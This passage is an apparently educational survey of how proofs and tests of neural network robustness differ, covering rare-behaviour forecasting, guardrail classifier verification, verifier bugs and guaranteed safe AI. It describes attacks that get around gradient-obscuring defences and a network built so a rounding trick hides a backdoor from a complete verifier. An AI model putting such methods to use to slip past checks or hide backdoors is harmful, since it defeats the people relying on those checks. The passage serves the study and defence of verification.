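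An evaluation has far fewer queries than a deployment, so it can miss rare bad outputs. If none of 1,000 evaluated queries exceeds the limit, the observed share within the limit is 100%, and the formula predicts that no future query will exceed it. But the same result is also consistent with 0.2% of queries exceeding the limit, or about 2,000 in every million.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts behaviors too rare to appear in an evaluation. It uses extreme value theory, which predicts unseen extremes from the largest values observed. For example, suppose that one query in 10 has a probability above 0.0001 of producing a harmful output, one in 100 has a probability above 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01. If the pattern continues, about one in 10,000 has a probability above 0.1. The forecast depends on the pattern continuing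 beyond the data and on future queries resembling those in the evaluation.

It also requires a probability of harm for each evaluated query. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that estimating this by repeated sampling took too much computation, so they used the model's probability of producing one fixed harmful text as a stand-in. This probability is quick to calculate, but a model can give the same harmful information in many other words, so two queries with the same probability for the fixed text may carry very different risks.

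Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their importance-sampling estimates. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests to an evaluation set and treated the other 70% as a deployment. Forecasts from the evaluation set closely matched the worst cases in the deployment set.

This was an easy test, because nearly every original request must have had rewrites in both the evaluation set and the "deployment" set. Splitting the data by original request would have shown whether the forecasts work for new topics. The "deployment" set was also only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, while a popular service may receive billions of queries a day. Real users don't choose their queries independently, since someone who gets a refusal can reword the request until the model complies.

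## How proofs and tests differ on the same model

A counterexample puts an upper limit on the robustness radius, and a proof puts a lower limit. For the classifier from the opening section, one of the linear bounds proved a radius of 0.357 at (0.3, 0.4), and the counterexample (0.71, 0.81) lies at a distance of 0.41. Together, these results show that the true radius is between 0.357 and 0.41, and its exact value is 0.4.

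A failed attack or a failed proof doesn't narrow this range. At a distance of 0.38, an attack on this classifier fails because no counterexample exists, and the same linear bound fails because it is too loose. The evaluator is left with neither a counterexample nor a proof, and could see the same result if the property were false and the attack were weak. People who treat a failed attack as evidence of safety tend to overestimate robustness, while those who treat a failed proof as evidence of danger tend to underestimate it.

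### A failure that random tests usually miss

Suppose that the network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ must never output more than 1.99 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The property is false because $y$ can reach 2. But the violations fill only a thin strip where $x_1$ exceeds 0.995, plus two tiny triangles at its corners, which together make up about 0.25% of the square. The probability that 100 uniform random tests all pass is

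$$(1 - 0.0025)^{100} \approx 78\%$$

A tester would need about 1,200 random tests for a 95% chance of finding a violation. Running that many takes little compute here, but the number needed can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. If a failure required each of ten inputs to be in the top tenth of its range, only one random test in 10 billion would find it.

A search that follows the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest, does much better. At (0.2, 0.1) both units are positive and $y = 2x_1$, so the search raises $x_1$. Eight steps of 0.1 take it to (1, 0.1), where $y$ is 2. A complete verifier also finds a violation, because it only has to maximise $2x_1$ in the case where both units are positive. An incomplete verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately is inconclusive, because its upper bound is still 3.

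However, the gradient search never moves if it starts where $x_1 < -|x_2|$, because both units are off there and the gradient is zero. This region covers a quarter of the square. Restarting from five random points reduces the chance of failure to about 0.1%, but restarts don't help if the gradient is useless everywhere.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences against attacks make the gradient useless without making the classifier more robust. If the example network first rounds its inputs to steps of 1/255, the output stays constant within each step and jumps between steps. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, but the violations remain. An attacker can get around this by running the network with the rounding but calculating the gradient as if there were none. The search then reaches $x_1 = 1$ as before.

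Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways in which defences obscure gradients and developed an attack for each:

| What obscures the gradient | How the attack gets around it |
|---|---|
| Rounding and other operations with no useful slope | Replace the operation with a smooth approximation, but only when calculating the gradient |
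| Random changes to the input or network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Very long computations, in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode | Search over different variables, chosen to avoid the long computation |

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed, without proof, that their defences could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obscured gradients. Against the new attacks, six of these kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, although some of these figures exclude the adversarial training (training on attacked images) that the designers had also proposed. The seventh kept 55%, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a perfect version of their attack would reduce this to zero. Plain adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on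 obscured gradients, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

The original evaluations weren't false, since the attacks their designers tried really had failed. The mistake was to treat these failures as evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than one with access.
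- An attack that may change the input without limit still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples where the gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

Many researchers came to treat a defence with none of these signs as sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the list doesn't cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had acknowledged.

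A standard set of attacks makes it harder for designers to test their own defences only against weak attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 published models. All but one had lower accuracy under attack than their designers had reported, often by more than 10%.

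The problem has continued since then. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced a recent defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% by adapting standard attacks to it. An earlier version of their report contained the opposite error, because a bug allowed image changes ten times larger than the limit. That kind of mistake is easier to catch, since anyone with the altered image can measure its distance from the original.

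### CLEVER, an estimate of a bound

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a robustness score meant to avoid the dependence on attacks. CLEVER estimates a lower limit on the robustness radius by dividing the margin between two classes by the steepest slope nearby. That slope is hard to calculate, so CLEVER estimates it by taking the gradient at many random points and applying extreme value theory.

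This should work on the example classifier. About 40% of the points within 0.5 of (0.3, 0.4) have the steepest slope, 4, so the samples would almost certainly include one of them and give a safe radius of 0.2, the same as the true Lipschitz constant gives.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the score can be far too high. He put the staircase function

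$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

in front of a network, which rounds each input up to the next of $c$ steps per unit. With $c = 255$, no input moves by more than 0.004, so a fragile network stays fragile. But every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and therefore extremely robust.

CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, but Goodfellow's example also works if steep ramps replace the jumps. If each ramp takes up a millionth of a step and the network has two inputs, 1,000 random points have only about a 0.2% chance of including one on a ramp. The slope there is a million times steeper than in the original network.

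The original paper reports that CLEVER scores agree well with the distances at which attacks succeed, but this is weak support because a staircase misleads gradient attacks and CLEVER in the same direction. CLEVER's designers later addressed the problem in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) by ignoring such steps when calculating the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues do. This helps only if the evaluator knows that a staircase is there, and Goodfellow points out that rounding inside the computer can have the same effect without any warning. He also notes that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its score is not itself a bound.

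### Attacked and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Researchers often compare robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. Attacked accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right under attack, is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit.

The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard has an accuracy of 93.68% on ordinary inputs and 73.71% under attack. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. The second entry adds one operation to the same model and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under an attack that accounts for obscured gradients.

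Certified accuracy is much lower. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists 40.39% for SortNet, a network whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, and 35.84% for the best ReLU network. Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant have long performed best in this setting, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

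These scores come from different networks, so the differences between them don't measure how loose the proofs are. The distillation paper reports both scores for the same networks. It trains a teacher on attacked images, then trains a student with the same architecture to imitate the teacher while keeping the student's interval bounds tight.

| Dataset and largest change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
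|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | Teacher | 99.47% | 98.97% | About 0 |
| | Student | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0 |
| | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0 |
| | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0 |
| | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

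"About 0" means that the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. For the digits, this is strong evidence that the proofs are too weak, because the teacher withstood the attack on 99% of images. The evidence is much weaker for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the model withstands the attack on only about four images in ten.

The 8/255 student's certified accuracy is 37.9 points below the leaderboard model's attacked accuracy. That gap has three parts:

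| Comparison | Difference | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard model and teacher, both attacked | 31.7 points | The leaderboard model is larger and trained on 300 million extra synthetic images |
| Teacher and student, both attacked | 5.3 points | The student also had to keep its bounds tight |
| Student, attacked and certified | 0.9 points | Proofs that failed or attacks that missed |

Measured this way, nearly all of the gap comes from the student being a weaker network, and loose proofs on the student account for at most 0.9 points. But developers accept weaker networks largely because verifiers can't handle the stronger ones, so loose proofs probably cause much more of the gap. It is unclear how much of the 31.7 points a larger student could recover. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major bottleneck, because better certified training has little practical value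 if nobody can finish the proofs in a reasonable time.

Neither score is likely to reach 100% at this radius. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that attacked accuracy will level off near 90% however much developers scale up their models. In a small study, they estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. The robustness property requires a model to keep the original label for those images, even though that label is now wrong.

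### A study of guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier is a separate model that flags harmful messages going into or out of a language model. Developers usually test it by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful content past it. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, instead tried to prove that such classifiers catch everything in a defined harmful region. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked them on toxic text.

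Since nobody can write down a formula for toxic text, they defined the region inside the network. Each classifier turns an exchange between a user and a model into a list of numbers $x$, then calculates a score between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which always rises with its input. The classifier flags the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Kezins and colleagues took 10,000 exchanges from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic text, and computed $x$ for each. They described these points in three ways: with one box around all of them, several boxes around clusters, and a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves.

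They rotated the boxes to fit the data closely. If coordinate $i$ of a box runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and $w$ is rotated to match, the lowest possible value before the sigmoid is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b$$

This is interval propagation through a single affine layer, which is exact for a single output. If $\sigma(z_{\min})$ exceeds $\tau$, the classifier flags every point in the box.

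No classifier passed, because the harmful region contained points that the classifier wouldn't flag, whether the region was one box or several, at both thresholds that Kezins and colleagues tried. One threshold balanced missed harm against false alarms. The other was the lowest score among 100 harmful test exchanges, so it caught all 100 by design. For Llama, the two thresholds were the same. For the Gaussian mixture, they calculated the share of the fitted distribution that scores above the threshold. The table's counts of harmless exchanges follow from the published precision and recall.

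| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | Harmless exchanges flagged, of 100 | Fitted distribution above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |

BERT's coverage depends heavily on the threshold because its fitted scores centre on about 0.5, close to the higher threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 raises coverage to 100%, but the classifier then also flags most harmless exchanges.

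The 100% figure describes a fitted curve and isn't a guarantee about real text. When Kezins and colleagues ran BERT on the 10,000 toxic exchanges, the lowest score was 0.070, so a threshold of 0.13 misses at least one of them. A rate with a few misses can still round to 100%.

The curves may also fit poorly. If 20% of toxic exchanges scored below Llama's threshold, the chance that none of 100 random ones would is about one in 5 billion. Either the test exchanges aren't typical of the 10,000, or the curve is wrong. Counting how many of the 10,000 score below the threshold would show which, without fitting a curve.

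The box results are weaker than they look. All three classifiers missed some of the exchanges used to build the boxes, with lowest scores of 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. A box around all the points includes those misses, so the single-box check was certain to fail. GPT-2's box also contained about 65 of 100 harmless exchanges, which the classifier should not flag. Llama's box instead covered too little, containing only 23% of new toxic exchanges.

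As with the safeNLP boxes, the worst corner may be a point that no text produces. If the 4,096 numbers in Llama's list all contributed equally and independently, the worst corner's score before the sigmoid would fall about 110 times as far below the centre's score as a typical point's does. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't turn the points they found back into text.

They conclude that red-teaming alone can't replace verification. This is logically true, but their experiments add little support. The real failures came from running the classifiers on existing toxic text, an ordinary test that is simpler than red-teaming. They didn't red-team the three classifiers, so their results can't show that verification found anything red-teamers would have missed. The proofs would also have covered only the final scoring step, not the transformer that turns text into $x$. The experiments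 do show that a small test can mislead, since Llama caught all 100 harmful test exchanges but gave one of the 10,000 a score of 0.003.

### What testing can cover

A test can include everything between the sensor and the final decision, while most proofs cover one network or part of one. Tests can also reveal failures that nobody thought to specify. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) mentions a Tesla driving system that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A drive at night could reveal that failure, which a robustness proof around daytime photographs of traffic lights wouldn't have covered.

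Testers can also use the conditions a system will meet in practice. Wang and colleagues list blur, rain, snow, changes in brightness and distorted transmission among the common causes of altered images. Evaluators usually measure the effects of these changes with benchmarks. Tocchetti and colleagues note that such changes are more likely in the real world than adversarial ones.

Some requirements have no formula. For example, a person can recognise a manipulative answer without being able to define manipulation. Burden and colleagues describe evaluations that rely on written rubrics or human judgement. Red-teamers can also follow up on a strange answer. However, the results still depend on which cases the testers try, and benchmark scores can be too high if a model has seen the questions in training.

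| | Tests and attacks | Proofs over a region |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The ability to run the model; gradient attacks also need the weights | The weights and architecture |
| Cost | One run per random test, dozens of runs per image for a strong attack | From seconds to hours per property, sometimes with no result |
| Coverage | The inputs tried, on any system that runs | Every input in a formally defined region, usually for one network |
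| Certain result | The property is false | The property is true; a complete verifier can also show that it is false |
| Usual error | Missing a failure | Failing to prove a true property, or proving one that doesn't match what people want |

Verifiers usually run an attack first, which can save a lot of time. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 student misclassifies 63.3% of the images, either unaltered or under attack, so the verifier needs to examine only the other 36.7%. It proves nearly all of these robust, leaving 0.85% of the test set undecided. Using both methods also helps catch faulty verifiers, because an image that was successfully attacked can't have a valid proof of robustness.

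## When a proof does not carry over to the deployed model

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical description of a network, but people use a program that runs on particular hardware, often after someone has compressed or retrained the model, and usually inside a larger system. Any of these differences, starting with the arithmetic, can make a correct proof largely irrelevant to what users get.

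### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as real numbers, but computers keep a fixed number of digits and round each result. In 64-bit arithmetic, $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because the first sum rounds back to $10^{20}$. Subtracting before adding gives the correct 2020.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that floating-point errors can invalidate proofs about normally trained networks. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and selected 32 images from each of two datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, that it had proven robust. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then found a point in the perturbation region where the margin was so close to zero that rounding could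 decide the label. Random pixel changes of up to 0.0000002 were often enough to make the network misclassify the image.

Jia and Rinard tried this attack against five ways of computing the same convolution in PyTorch and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. One of the five, the Winograd algorithm, is faster but rounds less accurately, and it accounted for 32 of the 82 successes. A user is unlikely to come across such a finely tuned image by accident. CROWN, a looser verifier, was also harder to fool. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones, so Jia and Rinard had to build a special network to fool it.

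Someone who controls the weights can do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed a network with a unit whose largest value is $\omega - \omega + 1$, where $\omega$ exceeds $2^{53}$. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but MIPVerify's solver adds in another order and gets 0, so in its calculation the unit is always off.

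Zombori and colleagues attached this unit to a digit classifier as a backdoor. A slightly bright pixel in the top left corner triggers whatever behaviour the attacker wants, but the network passes verification as before. They also spread $\omega$ over 20 or 50 layers to avoid suspiciously large weights, and this version fooled MIPVerify nearly every time. Making tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, probably because the two large terms no longer cancel. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

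The order of addition is hard to determine because it can depend on the hardware. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that parallel execution makes results vary. A slide presentation by Continental (2026) gives the example of adding 1, 1 and $2^{53}$. Adding the two ones first gives the exact answer, $2^{53} + 2$, but adding them to $2^{53}$ one at a time loses both and gives $2^{53}$.

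A verifier that rounds its intervals outwards still has this problem. If it adds the ones first, its interval contains only $2^{53} + 2$ and excludes the result from a machine that adds in the other order. The slides mention a verifier that handles different orders, but only as upcoming work.

### Proofs that include rounding

A global Lipschitz constant usually overstates how much a network's output can change, and this margin might be large enough to cover rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this idea on a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificates.

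Murray then added 1,000,000 to every unit in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at the standard radius. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the certified images. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

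The remedy is to require a larger margin. With the margin $m_j(x)$ over a rival class $j$ and its Lipschitz constant $L_j$, Murray's certifier accepts an input only if

$$m_j(x) > L_j\,\epsilon + E_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

where $E_j$ is a guaranteed limit on the effect of rounding at $x$ and everywhere else in the region. The opening section's classifier has a margin of 0.8 and a Lipschitz constant of 4 at (0.3, 0.4), which proves a radius of 0.2. If rounding could shift the margin by 0.01, the proven radius would fall to 0.1975.

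The next table gives certified accuracy for 32-bit networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used measurements from those runs to tighten $E_j$.

| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | Including rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion images | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
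| Particle physics data | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are very large compared with the radius. The method rejected every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample. ERAN, an older verifier that can also account for rounding, lost far more on CIFAR-10, falling from 41.26% to 3.00% even in a configuration that undercounts its rounding errors.

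At 16-bit precision, neither tool proved anything. The worst-case rounding error of a sum grows with the number of terms, and in 16-bit arithmetic, a sum over the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image can have a worst-case error larger than the combined size of its terms. In practice the errors mostly cancel, so 16-bit networks work well, but a worst-case proof can't assume they will cancel. Language models commonly run at 16 bits or fewer, so proofs that account for rounding error this way are unlikely to work for them without a better way to bound it.

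Another approach is to verify the network's code instead of its equations, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). According to Murray, the networks in the paper's benchmark have at most 170,000 parameters, and program verifiers solve few of the problems. Most leading tools, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, still assume real arithmetic.

### When a counterexample counts

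Rounding also makes it harder to judge a claimed counterexample. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance. For the network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $y$ never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. But a tool could submit (1.00001, 0), which lies just outside the square and gives 2.00002, and accepting it would make a correct proof look false.

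For 2026, the organisers required the input to meet the specification exactly. Ladner and colleagues describe how they then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and checked the output:

| Output in the reference run | Points for the tool | Effect on another tool's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | 10 | The proof counts as incorrect |
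| Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | None |
| Misses by more than 0.0001 | −150 | None |

Suppose the property is that $y$ stays below 2.00005. The input (1, 0) gives 2, which misses a violation by 0.00005, so a tool that submits it gets full points. A tool that proves the property also gets full points. This is lenient towards the first tool, but it stops a near miss from overturning a correct proof.

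The reference run also rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might fail on other hardware. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise under which verdicts are reproducible but still depend on the software.

### Bugs in verifiers

A sound method can still give false proofs if the program that implements it contains a bug. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property of a vision transformer benchmark on which no tool found a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound.

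Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then ran strong attacks and kept only the 206 chosen points that the attacks failed to find. The networks misclassify only a tiny area around each of these hidden counterexamples. In the two networks they examined, the correct class began less than 0.001 away from the counterexample on average.

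A verifier that claims a proof for any of these 206 problems must have a bug. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 when splitting on neurons, 7 when splitting inputs | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting on neurons, 4 when splitting inputs | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with tanh units, two vision transformers |
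| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None, but it doesn't support the transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | None, but it doesn't support the transformers |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a software library, auto_LiRPA. An average pooling layer slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so it calculated wrong bounds, without any warning, for networks whose windows overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors, although its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

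The shared bug also makes it less useful to check one tool's proofs against other tools' results, as competitions often do. If two tools use the same faulty library, their agreement is weak evidence that a proof is correct. PyRAT produced no false proofs, which is encouraging, but it proved fewer of the ordinary problems that Zhou and colleagues published alongside the trapped ones, so it had fewer chances to produce one.

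Those ordinary problems keep developers from assuming that every property is false. The version in the 2025 competition lacked this protection. Kaulen and colleagues state openly that all its instances have counterexamples, so a developer could have avoided every penalty on it by never reporting a proof.

### Proof certificates

When a verifier disproves a property, anyone can check the counterexample by running the network. A proof certificate makes a proof checkable too, because it records enough of the verifier's steps for a much smaller program to confirm the result.

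For example, the earlier proof that $y$ stays below 2.5 used three cases, where $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ are the inputs to the two ReLUs. A certificate could list the cases and an inequality for each:

| Case | Inequality | Largest value for inputs in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1 \le 0$ | $y \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1$ | 2 |
| $z_1 \ge 0,\ z_2 \le 0$ | $y \le x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| $z_1 \ge 0,\ z_2 \ge 0$ | $y \le 2x_1$ | 2 |

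The verifier may take hours to find these cases and inequalities for a real network. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the network's weights and that none of the limits reaches 2.5, which it can do with exact fractions. It would then reject any false proof caused by a bug in the verifier's search.

Isac and colleagues added similar certificates to Marabou in 2022. Zhou and colleagues point out that such certificates work only with the verifier that produces them, so they can't expose errors in most other tools. The checker must also read the network correctly, since one that made auto_LiRPA's mistake about pooling windows would have accepted the false proofs.

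Developers can instead prove that the verifier's code is correct, as was done for the certifier that Murray tested. Its mathematics was correct, but it still issued false certificates because its proof assumed real arithmetic. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, has verified Murray's theory but not the Python code that applies it.

### Changes after verification

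Even a correct proof covers only one version of a model. Developers often quantise a network before they deploy it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. If the constants in the opening section's classifier are stored as whole numbers, the 0.5 in the score for class 0 becomes 0. The network still picks class 0 at (0.3, 0.4), so a test on that input shows no change. The original network provably keeps class 0 when each input moves by up to 0.3, but the quantised one picks class 1 at (0.6, 0.7), which is within that range. Quantisation has reduced the robustness radius from 0.4 to 0.15.

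Real quantisation is usually much finer than this, and part of a proof may still hold. If the inputs can change by at most 0.1, the original margin is always at least 0.6. Quantisation lowers the margin by 0.5 everywhere, so it stays positive and the proof for this input range also holds for the quantised model. Differential verification applies the same idea to larger networks by bounding how much the outputs of two versions can differ over a region of inputs.

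An evaluator can also verify the quantised network directly. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, expresses the exact integer arithmetic of such a network as a mixed-integer program. Working in integers also removes the rounding problem, because adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers don't overflow.

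Fine-tuning can change every weight, so an evaluator normally has to repeat the proof afterwards. Guarantees built into the architecture, such as monotonicity from non-negative weights, are an exception.

Changing a language model's decoding rule can invalidate a bound even if the weights stay the same. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a single token. One unacceptable answer has a probability of 9%, and 91 acceptable answers have a probability of 1% each. At temperature 1, 91% of responses are acceptable, which meets a requirement of 90%. If the service always picks the most likely token, every response to that prompt is unacceptable.

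Users of an online service usually can't see which version of a model answered them. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol for checking that a provider ran the computation it claims to have run. Two machines may round differently even when both run the computation correctly, so the protocol allows small differences at each operation. It narrows any dispute to a single operation, which takes little computation to recheck. A successful check would link a proof to the model in use, although the proof might still not cover the harm that matters.

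### What the property leaves out

A model can provably satisfy a property and still fail in a way the property doesn't rule out. For example, ACAS Xu's head-on property permits a turn in the wrong direction. For text, evaluators usually can't write the requirement as a formula, so they often use a learned classifier as the oracle.

Suppose a verifier proves that at least 99% of a model's responses pass such a classifier, and that 3% of the passing responses are harmful. The true rate of harm is between about 3% and 4%, although the proof seems to limit it to 1%. To correct for this, an evaluator has to estimate the classifier's error rate by testing it on similar responses, so the final claim is partly statistical even if the rest of the calculation is rigorous. Training a model to pass the classifier makes the problem worse, because it rewards harmful responses that the classifier misses.

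*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a preprint from the company Ascendr, proposes certificates meant to show what a guarantee depends on. One of them covers answers based on retrieved documents. Learned models split an answer into claims and judge whether the documents support or contradict each one. The proof assistant Lean then certifies a calculation based on these judgements, such as that the contradicted claims stay below a set share of the answer. The certificate lists the learned models' judgements as assumptions.

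In a test on encyclopedia questions, this method caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted, with a false-block rate of 6.4%. A method based on text similarity also caught them all, but its false-block rate was 26.6%. Koomullil revised the hypotheses over several versions of the experiment before they all passed, so the result needs independent replication. The certificate can't catch a false claim if the retrieved documents contain the same error.

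### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending proofs to an AI system's effects on the world. They call this approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
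- **A verifier** produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is not enough, because a highly capable system may face situations that nobody has tried, and a single failure could be catastrophic. They want a standard for AI comparable to those in fields such as aviation, where engineers already have to show that the risk of a disaster is below a stated level. An AI system could propose a plan or a small controller for the verifier to check before anyone uses it, so the verifier need not analyze a huge network.

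The VerticalCAS benchmark from earlier is a small example. Its equations of motion are the world model, the rule about staying more than 100 feet apart is the specification, and tools such as CORA are the verifiers.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such proofs can't provide strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof shows what follows from a set of equations, but only observation can show whether the equations describe reality. Dickson also argued that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body. Even with a good model, people would need precise measurements of the starting conditions and would have to keep inspecting the equipment to make sure it still matches the model. Dickson doubted that advances in AI would remove these obstacles in time.

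The objection about measurements applies even to VerticalCAS. Its proofs assume that the other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, but aircraft transponders commonly report altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet. An evaluator can widen the starting range until it covers the measurement error. More generally, the usual reply to Dickson's argument is that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it includes every outcome that could happen. Designers can also add a monitor that switches to a simple backup when observations leave the modelled range.

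But a wider model makes the property harder to prove, and sometimes false. In VerticalCAS, one property that had been proved had a counterexample once the model allowed less helpful pilot responses. A wider model also can't include an effect that nobody thought of. The approach therefore looks most promising where people already understand the physics and can limit what the system does, and much less promising for biology or social effects. Progress has been slow even in the easier setting, since the closed-loop verdicts on small controllers barely changed between 2025 and 2026.

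Koomullil avoids most of Dickson's objection by making a smaller claim. The preprint doesn't try to prove that an answer is true of the world, because that would require a formal description of the world. It certifies only the steps around a language model where the data already has a fixed structure, and combines these local guarantees into one for the whole pipeline. If stage $j$ multiplies any disturbance by at most $g_j$, and stage $i$ tolerates a disturbance of up to $m_i$, the pipeline tolerates an input change of up to

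$$B = \min_i \frac{m_i}{g_1 g_2 \cdots g_{i-1}}$$

If the first stage can double a disturbance and the second can triple it, a third stage that tolerates a disturbance of 0.6 limits the input change to 0.1. These factors multiply, as in the product bound on a Lipschitz constant, so the limit can become very small in a long pipeline.

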